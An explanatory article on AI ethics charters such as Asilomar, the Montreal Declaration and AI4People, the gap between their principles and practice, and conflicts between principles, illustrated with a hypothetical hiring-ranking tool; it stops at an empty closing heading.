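# AI ethics charters and trustworthy-AI procedures: why stated principles are hard to put into practice

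## What is an AI ethics charter, and how does it differ from a procedural framework?

An AI ethics charter is a published list of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI), such as fairness, privacy and human control. Whoever issues it commits to respecting these principles or urges others to do so. Charters usually don't specify how to meet this commitment or how others could check that it has been met. Companies, governments, universities and international bodies have written many such charters since 2017. A procedural framework is a set of tasks that a standards body, a regulator or a company sets out for the people who build or use AI. It specifies who must do each task, what records they must keep and what checks their work must pass.

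Charters and procedural frameworks differ in degree. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) published five principles for AI together with 20 recommendations to policymakers and others, so their charter already included part of a plan for action. Companies' documents also vary in how much procedure they include. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, noted that the software company SAP added an ethics steering committee and an advisory panel to its principles, and that IBM gave its employees a set of recommended actions and questions. Tieto, an IT services firm, committed itself to "harness AI for good, for the planet and humankind" but announced no clear change to its practice. Procedures, in turn, always rest on values, because somebody has to decide that unequal treatment is worth testing for before anybody can schedule the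 test.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company builds software that ranks job applicants based on their applications, so that recruiters interview only the people near the top. The company promises in its ethics charter to be fair. In a trial run, 600 men and 400 women apply, and the software shortlists 120 of the men (20%) and 40 of the women (10%).

Nobody can tell from the charter whether the tool is fair. A manager may argue that the men had more experience on average. A critic may reply that the tool learned to give weight to that kind of experience from years when the company hired mostly men. Both can sincerely endorse the charter's line about fairness.

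The company could also adopt a procedure in which a testing team compares the tool's shortlisting rates for men and women before launch, using applications that the tool has not seen. If the rates differ by more than a margin that the company fixed in advance, the team has to find out why and write down what it found. A named executive reads the report and has the authority to stop the launch. Once the tool is in use, the team repeats the test every three months.

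This procedure does not make the tool fair, because someone still chose the margin and chose to compare men with women rather than, for example, older applicants with younger ones. But an auditor or a rejected applicant's lawyer could now ask for the report and check whether the company did what it committed to do, which they couldn't do with the charter alone.

The test before launch covers only one point in the tool's lifecycle, the stages a system passes through from the decision about its purpose to its retirement. Schiff and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review of ethics tools, list seven stages: developing the business case, design, obtaining data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. Their list leaves out retirement, when the company must decide what to do with the applications it has stored. Fairness requires different work at each stage. When obtaining data, someone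 has to ask whose past applications the tool will learn from. During monitoring, someone has to notice if a different mix of people starts applying and the old test results no longer hold. At the start, someone ought to ask whether a machine should rank these applicants at all, because a team that first considers fairness during testing has already assumed that it should.

### The gap, and three questions about it

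The principles-to-practice gap is researchers' term for the difference between the values an organisation endorses and what it does when it builds or uses AI. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) argues that writers on AI ethics had concentrated on the principles, the "what", and neglected the "how". Charters mostly did not contain practical resources to help with ethical considerations, though 79% of technology workers in a survey cited by the paper wanted such resources.

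Further years of writing charters did not close the gap between principles and practice. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme and a European industry association, reports broad agreement on principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability, but persistent difficulty in applying them in daily operations. The difficulty is worst in regulated fields like healthcare and law, where it can be unclear what responsible design would look like.

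"Gap" is a loose word that covers at least three separate questions. The first is whether anyone has specified the value, which means turning it into something definite enough to do, measure or check. The second is whether anyone has carried it out. The third is whether anyone enforces it, so that failure to carry it out leads to a consequence such as a blocked launch, a fine or a lost licence.

It is hard to turn a principle into a specific requirement. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes moving from high-level principles to mid-level norms, and then to low-level requirements. For the ranking tool, the principle is "be fair". A norm under it might be that equally qualified men and women should have the same chance of an interview. The manager and the critic agreed about fairness but would disagree about this norm. A requirement under the norm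 might set a maximum difference between their interview rates, measured on a given set of applications. Mittelstadt argues that people make a new moral choice at each step and have to justify it separately, so wide agreement on the principle lends no support to the requirement.

A company can do well on one of the three questions and badly on another. It may specify a value by writing down an exact margin, then fail to carry it out by skipping the test when the launch date is close. Or the team may run the test and report that women reach the shortlist half as often as men, but enforcement is missing if the executive launches the tool anyway and nobody faces consequences. Conversely, a regulator might fine any company that fails to file its test report, and the company might file on time every quarter but use a measure that misses the people the tool actually disadvantages. Participants in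 RAi UK's workshop worried about something close to this last case when they warned against superficial "box-ticking".

The remedies therefore differ. A sharper definition of fairness won't make a company act on test results it ignores. Heavier fines might, but they won't help an engineer decide which definition to use.

### Principlism, and why AI authors borrowed it

Many charters take their form from medicine. Principlism is a method of moral reasoning that starts from a few mid-level principles instead of one complete moral theory. Its standard version comes from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Their four principles are easy to state, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make germs more dangerous, puts them roughly like this:

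- autonomy: respect people's own choices;
- non-maleficence: do not harm others;
- beneficence: benefit others by protecting or promoting their well-being;
- justice: share benefits and burdens fairly.

According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, Beauchamp and Childress separated non-maleficence, the duty not to injure, from beneficence, the duty to help, because people ordinarily consider the first duty stricter. For example, a surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling patient, even to save somebody else. The *Belmont Report*, a US commission's guidelines for research on human subjects from the same period, treated the two as one duty.

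The method appealed to doctors because it let them focus on the case in front of them. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can still share these four principles. According to *Specific Features of Medical Ethics*, any plausible moral theory will support some version of each principle, and careful reflection on everyday decisions shows that people already follow them. The principles are not ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* describes them as binding *prima facie*, meaning that each one holds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand.

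*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) describes two operations for applying principles to a single case: specification, described above, and balancing, which means deciding which principle gives way when they conflict. Experiments on dangerous germs, for example, might benefit humanity greatly but expose people to a risk they never agreed to, so beneficence conflicts with autonomy. The ranking tool raises a milder conflict, because the company has to know each applicant's sex to compare men's and women's rates, and some applicants would rather not disclose it. Two developers who face the same conflict may well balance the principles differently, and nothing in the list of principles shows that either has made a mistake.

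Floridi and colleagues used this method because they had collected 47 principles from six earlier documents and needed a way to order them. The four medical principles fitted surprisingly well. The researchers thought this was because bioethics, of all the branches of applied ethics, most resembles the ethics of digital technology. Both have to deal with new kinds of agents, new kinds of beings that agents affect, and new environments. But they found the four principles incomplete and added a fifth, explicability. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) defines explicability by two questions, which an applicant ranked 300th by the tool could reasonably ask: how does the system work, and who is responsible for the way it works?

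Mittelstadt suspects that the connection with medicine also lent AI ethics a credibility it had not earned. Medicine never relied on the principles alone. The Belmont Report followed its three principles with three applications: informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the selection of research subjects. Doctors also answered to ethics committees, licensing boards and malpractice law. *Ethics as a service* (2021) draws the hopeful conclusion that medical and research ethics prove abstract principles can be put into practice. They do, but only for principles backed by committees and licensing, and AI charters mostly borrowed the principles without that backing.

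*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) raises a different objection. It argues that by carrying a principles-based approach over from medicine to "the context of AI", writers encouraged the idea that AI is a separate moral territory that needs entirely new principles. The ranking tool shows why one might resist that idea. Hiring had rules against discrimination long before it was automated, and a company that writes its AI principles from scratch may overlook them.

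### From 2017 to 2026

The run of charters began in January 2017, when participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, drew up a set of principles. A forum in Montreal that November led to a second set, and AI4People followed with its own in November 2018. Guidelines with official backing appeared in 2019. The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April, and on 22 May the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) announced that 42 countries had adopted its principles. Morley and colleagues report that by then more than 70 such documents had appeared in the previous three years.

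Procedures and laws came after the charters. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a framework for managing AI risks, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helped publish a standard for how organisations manage AI. In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, a binding regulation. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* notes that recital 27 of the Act refers back to the 2019 guidelines. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature.

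Organisations were still writing charters in 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) adopted one on 26 January, meant to keep its judges in full control of judicial procedures when they use AI. In February, a summit in New Delhi produced a declaration of voluntary principles, which more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

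The newest charter dates from 4 December 2026. King Charles met AI leaders that September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then worked out ten principles in confidential talks with participants, who included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The charter says AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as quoted in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026). *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the charter also calls for AI's benefits and burdens to be shared fairly. This is almost word for word the medical principle of justice from 47 years earlier.

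The foundation said in its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The King hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation". Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said of his profession that "it is on us to turn these principles into responsible practice". To him, that meant being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's lifecycle, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being able to step in when something goes wrong.

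## What did the early charters commit people to, and how were they written?

The charters from Asilomar, Montreal and AI4People appeared within two years of each other, but their authors worked differently. At Asilomar, invited experts voted on draft principles. In Montreal, researchers wrote a short list, then spent most of a year discussing it with the public. AI4People's committee read existing charters, including Asilomar's and a draft of Montreal's, and condensed them.

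### Asilomar: a vote among invited experts

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, held its conference at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017. More than 100 people attended, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The technology site Gizmodo listed engineers, roboticists, physicists, economists, philosophers and legal scholars among them. CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre for research on threats to humanity's survival, called the meeting a sequel to the institute's Puerto Rico meeting two years earlier.

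The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference's organisers tried to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. Before the conference, they gathered views from existing reports into a long list, merged those that overlapped, surveyed the attendees about the result and revised it heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added some new ones and, in several cases, wrote competing versions of the same one. The institute then asked all attendees which versions they supported. The final list contained 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of attendees.

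With a threshold that high, slightly more than a tenth of the voters can block any sentence, so a sentence passes only if almost nobody objects to it. Principle 18 reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." That would be hard to vote against, but it doesn't specify who should avoid the race or what they should give up to do so. The institute's account doesn't list the versions that failed, so outsiders can't tell what the vote removed.

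People who supported the same sentence also sometimes understood it differently. Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but told the Future of Life Institute that this one bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from problems like job loss. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist who signed, took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

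The published list, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has three groups:

- Five principles on research. For example, funders should also pay for work on safety, law and ethics, and teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.
- Thirteen on ethics and values, including safety, privacy, human control and shared prosperity.
- Five on longer-term issues. One calls for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. Another would allow superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, only for the benefit of all humanity.

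The institute counts 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories declared their support but did not take on any duty that someone else could check.

In June 2023, Assembly Member Hoover introduced the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a resolution with 52 Democrats and 18 Republicans as sponsors. By late August it had passed the Assembly and gone to a judiciary committee. The resolution would express the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, but it would not require California developers to do anything new.

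### Montreal: a public consultation

Nine researchers wrote the first version of the Montreal Declaration, and the Université de Montréal presented it on 3 November 2017, at the end of a two-day forum. The nine included Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher who had also been at Asilomar, and Joëlle Pineau, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory in the city. Their draft was based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. In their report on the *Montréal Declaration*, Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino (2018) say the draft was deliberately simple so that the public could interpret and complete it.

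Between February and October 2018 the organisers held 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and people with a professional stake in AI. Some were three-hour sessions in public libraries, and others lasted a whole day. In groups of five to eight, participants discussed short stories set in 2025. The Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* describes one story in which a robot looks after an elderly woman with dementia, prepares her pills and lets her family check every interaction. Participants asked whether she would want her family to know everything about her, and whether relatives and medical staff would still be responsible for her care.

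Dilhac and colleagues describe the discussion at one table, where eight citizens in a Montreal library read a story about self-driving cars with their own fenced lanes. In the story, some walkers and cyclists disrupt these lanes, knowing that the cars' software protects people outside the car. The group worried about hackers, but also that the cars' settings might differ by social class and that people would lose the freedom to travel on a whim. They proposed training for the public, similar to a driver's licence, and an all-party committee with the power to decide how to respond to incidents. They also wrote a headline for a newspaper of March 2020, "First autonomous mobility literacy workshop held."

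The final version, from December 2018, has ten principles. Five of the original values survived largely unchanged: well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy and responsibility. Justice became two principles, one on discrimination and the exclusion of minorities and the other on the distribution of wealth and power, because participants had used the word for both concerns. Solidarity, caution and environmental sustainability were new. Knowledge no longer has a separate principle, though parts of it reappear under autonomy as a call for digital literacy. Participants had also asked for a principle of explainability, so that people could see which criteria an algorithm had used, but the drafters put this under democratic participation.

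Several of the differences between the two lists match what people said in the workshops, but comparing the lists can't separate the public's influence from the experts' own rethinking. Dilhac and colleagues acknowledge that expert committees analysed and expanded what participants had said, so the declaration is not a simple record of the workshops. The participants weren't a cross-section of Quebec either. The organisers had wanted groups as diverse as possible in social background and generation, but most participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34.

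The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) divides its ten principles into 62 numbered sub-principles, some of them quite specific. Anyone who uses a chatbot should be able to tell easily whether they are talking to a machine. Public authorities must open the code of their decision-making algorithms to everyone, unless misuse would be seriously dangerous. A human being must make any final decision that affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, "where time and circumstance permit". A company that let the ranking tool from the earlier example reject applicants automatically would arguably break this rule.

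The ten principles have no order of priority, but Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the project, explained to Canada's Parliament how they could still settle a conflict. According to his testimony on openparliament.ca, privacy may count for less in medicine than elsewhere, provided that the use of the data helps to improve patients' health and the patients consent. The first condition comes from the well-being principle and the second from autonomy. This is the "balancing" of medical ethics, with the conditions written down so that other people can apply them.

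The report also makes eight policy recommendations, mainly to people and institutions in Quebec and Canada, and divides them into more than thirty measures. The recommendation on audits and certification is the most procedural. Existing institutions would audit algorithms that present a high social risk, before they reach the market and while they are in use. Every AI system in a public organisation would need a certificate, and a public online library would list the certified systems. People could report suspected problems on a whistleblowing platform. Another recommendation is for an independent organisation to monitor AI's social effects, consult citizens and report twice a year on how public algorithms perform. The rest concern digital literacy, ethics training for engineers, inclusion, political disinformation, poorer countries and the environment.

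### AI4People: six charters condensed into five principles

AI4People began in February 2018 as a project of Atomium-EISMD, a European institute. The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its scientific committee of 12 experts. Most of the paper's authors worked at universities, but some came from industry, including IBM. They decided against writing another set of principles from scratch because so many organisations had already done so.

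Floridi and colleagues took 47 principles from six existing sets: the Asilomar principles, the 2017 draft from Montreal, and documents from the engineering association IEEE, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (an advisory body to the European Commission), a House of Lords committee and the Partnership on AI (an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups). They then sorted these under the four principles of medical ethics.

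The committee put Montreal's well-being and the House of Lords' "common good" under beneficence. It put privacy under non-maleficence, along with Asilomar's warnings about an arms race and self-improving AI. Its idea of autonomy was more exact than that of its sources. People willingly hand over some decisions when they use AI, so autonomy means keeping the power to choose which decisions to hand over, and to take them back, rather than making every decision themselves. For example, a pilot can turn off the autopilot.

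Floridi and colleagues concluded that their five principles capture the meaning of all 47. That is a strong claim, and their own analysis gives reasons to doubt it. They admitted that the sources left unclear whether non-maleficence applies to the people who develop AI or to the technology itself, "Frankenstein or his monster". And they found three different meanings of justice:

- using AI to correct past wrongs, such as unfair discrimination;
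- sharing the benefits of AI;
- preventing new harms, such as damage to existing social institutions.

These meanings lead to different demands on the ranking tool. Someone who wants to correct past wrongs may want it to shortlist more women than the company's old recruiters did, while someone who wants to prevent new harms may be content if it shortlists at least as many. Sharing the benefits of AI has little to do with the shortlist.

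### Why AI4People added explicability

The charters also called for AI systems to be understandable and for someone to be held to account for them, demands that did not fit under the four medical principles. The Asilomar principles used the word "transparency", the European ethics group "accountability" and the House of Lords committee "intelligibility". The IEEE document used both "transparency" and "accountability", and the Partnership on AI wanted systems to be "understandable and interpretable". Floridi and colleagues combined these demands in a fifth principle, explicability.

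They argued for it by extending the comparison with medicine. In a hospital, it is usually clear who is the doctor and who is the patient, but with AI the same people can be either, depending on the circumstances. The situation is also very unequal, because a small fraction of humanity designs systems that change nearly everyone's life, and often only experts, if anyone, can see how they work.

Explicability also differs in kind from the other four principles, because people need it to apply them. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without some understanding of what it does. People can't sensibly decide whether to hand a decision to a machine unless they know how it would decide. If the outcome is unjust, someone has to establish why before they can hold the right person or organisation responsible. A principle of justice doesn't help an applicant who suspects that the ranking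 tool discriminates against women if she can't find out how it scored her.

A weakness of explicability is that it combines intelligibility and accountability, and a system can have one without the other. Anyone could understand a hiring tool that gave ten points for every year of experience, but the software company and the employer might each blame the other for choosing that rule. Conversely, an employer could accept liability for every unlawful rejection by a neural network that nobody could interpret. A company that ticked a box marked "explicable" could mean either, so it is safer to ask separately whether the tool is intelligible and who is accountable for it.

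The final text from Montreal is more precise here because it distinguishes between intelligibility and justifiability. A system is intelligible if a person with the necessary knowledge can understand how it operates, and the declaration requires this only for the system's creators. A decision is justifiable if there are real reasons for it that someone can express in ordinary language, and the people it affects should be able to understand those reasons. For example, a job applicant who didn't get an interview wants to know why, but rarely wants to see the mathematical model.

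### AI4People's twenty recommendations

The five principles became the best-known part of the paper, and the European Commission's expert group drew on them for its 2019 guidelines. But Floridi and colleagues presented them as a basis for 20 recommendations, which they grouped by verb: three things to assess, eight to develop, six to incentivise and three to support.

Several of the recommendations are about what should happen when AI harms someone. The committee wanted governments to assess whether existing institutions, such as the civil courts, can provide redress. For cases where they can't, it suggested an AI ombudsperson to make sure that somebody audits allegedly unfair systems, a complaints process similar to a freedom of information request, and compulsory liability insurance for some classes of AI products. Less reliable robots would cost more to insure, so the insurance would also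 put a price on risk. The committee also wanted new legal procedures that would let courts examine algorithmic decisions, including ways to disclose commercially sensitive information.

Other recommendations call for checking systems before or during use. They include auditing mechanisms to find unwanted consequences such as unfair bias, and agreed measures of trustworthiness, so that customers could compare products on trust as well as price. A new EU agency would evaluate and supervise AI products, much as the European Medicines Agency does with drugs, and a monitoring system would track them after release. The committee also considered requiring companies to have a "corporate ethical review board".

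Some items on the list would help developers rather than restrict them. The committee wanted financial support for socially beneficial AI, and special zones with lighter regulation where developers could test their systems. It thought that underusing AI because of fear or clumsy regulation was also a risk.

### Three charters compared

The three charters overlap in their themes, but they differ a good deal in what they contain on fairness, transparency and accountability.

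| | Asilomar | Montreal, final version | AI4People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Conference attendees and the Future of Life Institute | University researchers, after a public consultation | A committee of experts |
| Audience | Not stated; mostly researchers and developers | Anyone who wants to take part in responsible AI development; politicians | Mainly national and European policymakers |
| Fairness | Broad sharing of benefits and prosperity; no principle on discrimination | No discrimination; less inequality; diverse development teams | Three meanings of justice, including an end to unfair discrimination |
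| Transparency | Reasons for harm; explanations of judicial decisions | Intelligibility for creators; reasons for the people affected | The "how does it work?" half of explicability |
| Accountability | Designers and builders share moral responsibility | Only humans can be responsible | The "who is responsible?" half, with proposals for redress |

The Asilomar principles leave a large gap on fairness. Of the 23 principles, a company could satisfy all those that mention benefit or prosperity and still run a ranking tool that shortlists women half as often as men. Principle 11, on compatibility with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, comes closest to ruling this out. The principles were also criticized within weeks for their treatment of transparency. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called the two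 relevant principles "much too narrow" because they apply only to harm and to judicial decisions. He pointed out that many actions of advanced AI will be too complex and subtle for people to notice. The public might therefore not know that there was any harm to ask about.

Montreal's weak point is accountability. Under the responsibility principle, it isn't reasonable to blame the people who developed or used a system for harm it causes if it was reliable and used as intended. This would leave the victim with nobody to turn to, which AI4People's insurance scheme was supposed to prevent. The glossary makes the problem worse by defining reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%. Read literally, the two passages together would excuse the makers of a system that fails almost half the time. The drafters can hardly have meant that, but it shows what can happen when someone tries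 to use a charter as a rule.

The charters also differ in their verbs. Asilomar uses "must" in only three principles, those on personal data and liberty, on catastrophic risks, and on self-improving AI, and "should" in nearly all the others. In Montreal's final version, all ten main principles use "must". AI4People's principles are noun phrases without any such verb, and its recommendations are instructions to assess, develop, incentivise or support.

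The "must" in Montreal's charter doesn't bind people more tightly than Asilomar's "should", because nobody who ignores it faces a penalty. It expresses how strongly the drafters felt. The subject of the verb matters more. In both charters, most sentences are about AI systems, which should be safe or must not reproduce discrimination. A system can't take on a duty, and these sentences don't specify whether the data supplier, the engineer or the employer has it. Montreal's caution principle is an exception, since it applies to "every person involved in AI development". But if everyone is responsible for foreseeing harm, each person can assume that a colleague is doing it.

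### What an engineer could do on Monday

Suppose an engineer who works on the ranking tool reads all three charters and wants to act on what she has read about explaining decisions.

Under Asilomar's principle 7, "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." She can start immediately by making the software save every application with its score, the shortlist cut-off and the model version, so that the team can reconstruct what happened if a rejected applicant complains. But she can't tell from the principle whether a rejection is a harm, who may ask for the reason, or how long to keep the applications, given that another Asilomar principle gives people control over their data. Her records may also show that an applicant scored 41 when the cut-off was 55, without showing how the model arrived at that score.

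The Montreal Declaration gives her more specific guidance. Under its principle of democratic participation, a justification has to reveal the most important factors behind the decision, and it should take the same form as one people would demand from a human. She can draft a rejection letter that names the main factors and, as a rough test, ask a recruiter whether it resembles the reasons a good recruiter would give. She still has to decide how many factors to include and how to extract them from the model, which may be hard.

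AI4People's principle of explicability covers two questions, "how does it work?" and "who is responsible?" Someone applying the principle to recruitment software can answer the second quickly if an executive agrees to be named as responsible. For the first, AI4People recommended frameworks for explanation, which would probably differ by industry, and wanted professional associations to help write them. If nobody has written one for recruitment software, the person applying the principle can only wait or create one.

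The more detailed text helps her more, but none of the three charters, not even Montreal's, defines when she has done enough.

### Were the charters only normative?

A common complaint about the early charters is that they were purely normative, describing what AI ought to be like but not how to get there. This is largely true of the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for funding and cooperation but propose no audit, regulator or complaints process.

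The other two documents, Montreal's report and AI4People's paper, do propose audits, certification, oversight bodies and ways to report problems. Critics who quote only the lists of principles leave out these proposals, which were meant to make the principles work. One of Montreal's measures is that developers should test their systems on different populations to uncover differences in treatment. This is essentially what the testing team did in the ranking tool example when it compared men with women.

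Still, the complaint is partly justified. Montreal's measure doesn't include a margin beyond which a difference becomes unacceptable. AI4People's committee recommended "agreed-upon metrics" for trustworthiness but did not propose any. Eight of its recommendations begin with "develop", and in these it mostly asked others to design a framework, a mechanism or an agency. It said much more about which institutions should exist than about what their inspectors would do. Most of these proposals were also for governments, so a company could adopt the principles and ignore the recommendations without contradicting itself.

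The people who wrote the charters didn't think principles would be enough. The Future of Life Institute published comments from signatories "to start the discussion", and included Weld's doubts among them. Floridi and colleagues wanted to move the debate from principles to policies and good practice, and called their recommendations a "living document" that would need continuous effort. In Montreal, people asked the organisers whether there were already too many manifestos, and whether the project was a vain academic exercise. Dilhac and colleagues printed these questions in their report and conceded that all of them had some merit. They also complained that people too often forget reports and recommendations as soon as they come out.

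Dilhac told Parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the declaration was not binding but was meant to guide standards, legislation and regulation. He compared it to the Helsinki Declaration, the medical profession's statement of ethics for research on human subjects, which isn't binding either. He said industry had to be involved, but companies should stop wanting to write the ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, or the laws in place of parliaments. His own group had already begun trying to turn its principles into industrial standards.

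## Do the charters agree, or only use the same words?

By 2018, charters were appearing faster than people could compare them. Jessica Fjeld, who studied them at Harvard University, recognised the same vocabulary in each new one but wondered, "how similar was it really?" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Her team and two others tried to find out by collecting charters and counting the principles that recurred.

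### Three surveys

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. They searched web pages that listed such documents, then ran keyword searches on Google. Two researchers read the texts and marked words such as "disclosure", "equity" and "liability", and the team sorted these into 11 principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence and responsibility (60 each) and privacy (47). Only six documents mentioned solidarity, and no principle appeared in all 84.

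*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues in January 2020, compared 36 prominent documents and found eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. The researchers called these a "normative core". But the themes covered 47 separate principles, and they still described the global conversation about AI as "fractured".

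The largest of the three surveys, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200 documents and found 17 recurring principles.

The totals of 8, 11 and 17 depend mostly on how finely each team sorted the principles, so they don't show that agreement grew or shrank. Jobin and colleagues, for example, counted "redress" under justice, but another team could just as reasonably have counted it under responsibility.

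### What the counts can and can't show

Counting the topics in charters is a good way to find out what their writers think about and overlook. Only 14 of the 84 documents mentioned sustainability, although AI uses a lot of energy. References to preventing harm outnumbered references to doing good by about three to two. Jobin and colleagues also looked at where the documents came from. They traced 20 to the United States and 14 to the United Kingdom, but none to an individual country in Africa or South America. English search terms probably exaggerated that imbalance, but are unlikely to have created it.

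Agreement is harder to judge from the counts. A document that mentions privacy once counts as much as one that devotes a chapter to it. The documents also weren't independent. The list of 84 includes AI4People's paper, all six documents that AI4People condensed, and the European guidelines that drew on AI4People. It also includes two editions of the IEEE's document and three reports from one research institute, AI Now. A principle copied from one charter into another raises the count by one, even though nobody has reached the same conclusion separately.

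### The case that the agreement is real

The agreement is still meaningful, because the lists could have had little in common. Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government bodies 18, and these groups often want different things from AI policy.

A shared list also changes which arguments people can make. Once everyone accepts transparency as a value, a company whose ranking tool rejects applicants for secret reasons has to justify the secrecy. It can argue that disclosure would be expensive or would help applicants cheat, but it can't easily argue that secrecy is a good thing or that nobody needs to answer for the tool.

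Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) argues that campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote a voluntary public commitment back at a company that breaks it. This works even when the commitment is vague, if the company's conduct is bad enough. For example, a company that targets children with manipulative design can't claim it merely has a different concept of serving humanity.

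### The case that the agreement is verbal

Jobin and colleagues found much less agreement when they looked at what the documents meant by each principle. The documents' writers differed in how they interpreted the principles, why they thought them important, what and whom they applied them to, and how they wanted them carried out.

Transparency, the most popular principle, meant different things in different charters. Some writers wanted developers to disclose their source code, and others wanted them to disclose how they use data, what a system's limitations are, or how much money they invest in AI. A company could publish a system's code without telling anyone that it uses the system to screen job applicants. Few documents defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". They also disagreed about whether an AI system could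 itself be accountable in the way a human is. The intended beneficiaries of AI ranged from customers to "all sentient creatures".

Some of these differences follow the interests of the charters' writers. Companies tended to highlight benefits to customers, and they referred to discrimination much less than to fairness or bias. To make systems more transparent, they mostly suggested technical solutions, whereas data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly suggested audits. These choices suit companies because an engineer can reduce bias by adjusting a model without involving outsiders, while a finding of discrimination may end in court.

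Philosophers call an idea "essentially contested" when people agree that it is valuable but keep disagreeing, for good reasons, about what it requires. Fairness and dignity are standard examples. More careful drafting won't remove this kind of disagreement, because it comes from wanting different things rather than from confusion about the word. So the counts are good evidence that charter writers agree on which topics any developer should have to address, but poor evidence that they would approve of the same ranking tool.

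### When principles conflict

People who define every principle the same way can still disagree about what to do, because the principles conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues made this their main criticism of the charters in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019). In one of their examples, accuracy conflicts with fairness because an algorithm may predict better on average while treating some groups worse. In another, personalisation conflicts with solidarity. If a health insurer can predict each customer's illnesses, it can offer healthy people a cheaper policy, but then the sick have to pay more, and people stop sharing the risk of bad luck. Charters generally list both principles in such conflicts without saying which should take priority.

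Jobin and colleagues noticed that developers need larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias, which conflicts with the principle that people should control their own data. The company with the ranking tool could easily run into this conflict.

Suppose the tool learned from 10,000 past applications, 500 of them from disabled people. With so few examples, it may have learned to treat a career break for medical treatment as a lack of commitment. The company can't check, because it never asked applicants about disabilities. It now writes to all the applicants, and 200 of the 500 disclose their disability. The testing team finds that the tool shortlists 15% of these 200, compared with 19% of everyone else.

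With 200 responses, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the four-point difference could be due to chance. If all 500 people had answered, the margin would be about three points, and the team would have to take the same difference seriously. The 200 who replied may also be unrepresentative, since people who expect discrimination have the most reason not to reply.

The company has several options:

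- It could make future applicants disclose disabilities. This would be best for detecting unfairness and worst for privacy.
- It could keep disclosure voluntary and accept that it may miss a real disadvantage.
- It could guess who is disabled from the text of the applications. Nobody would have to answer a question, but nobody would have consented either.
- It could pay an outside body to collect the answers and report only the shortlisting rates. This makes the conflict milder, but applicants would have to trust the outside body, and some would still refuse.

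A manager could cite a charter's principle of justice to defend the first option and its principle of privacy to defend the second. If the charter ranked privacy above justice, it would rule out the first option.

But a strict ranking would forbid even a tiny loss of privacy for a large gain in fairness. Medical ethics leaves its principles unranked partly for this reason. The company needs a rule about who decides, what they have to consider and whether the applicants have a say. Dilhac's conditions for using medical data, that the use improves patients' health and that patients consent, are closer to such a rule than any ranking would be.

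### The Dumfries House Principles

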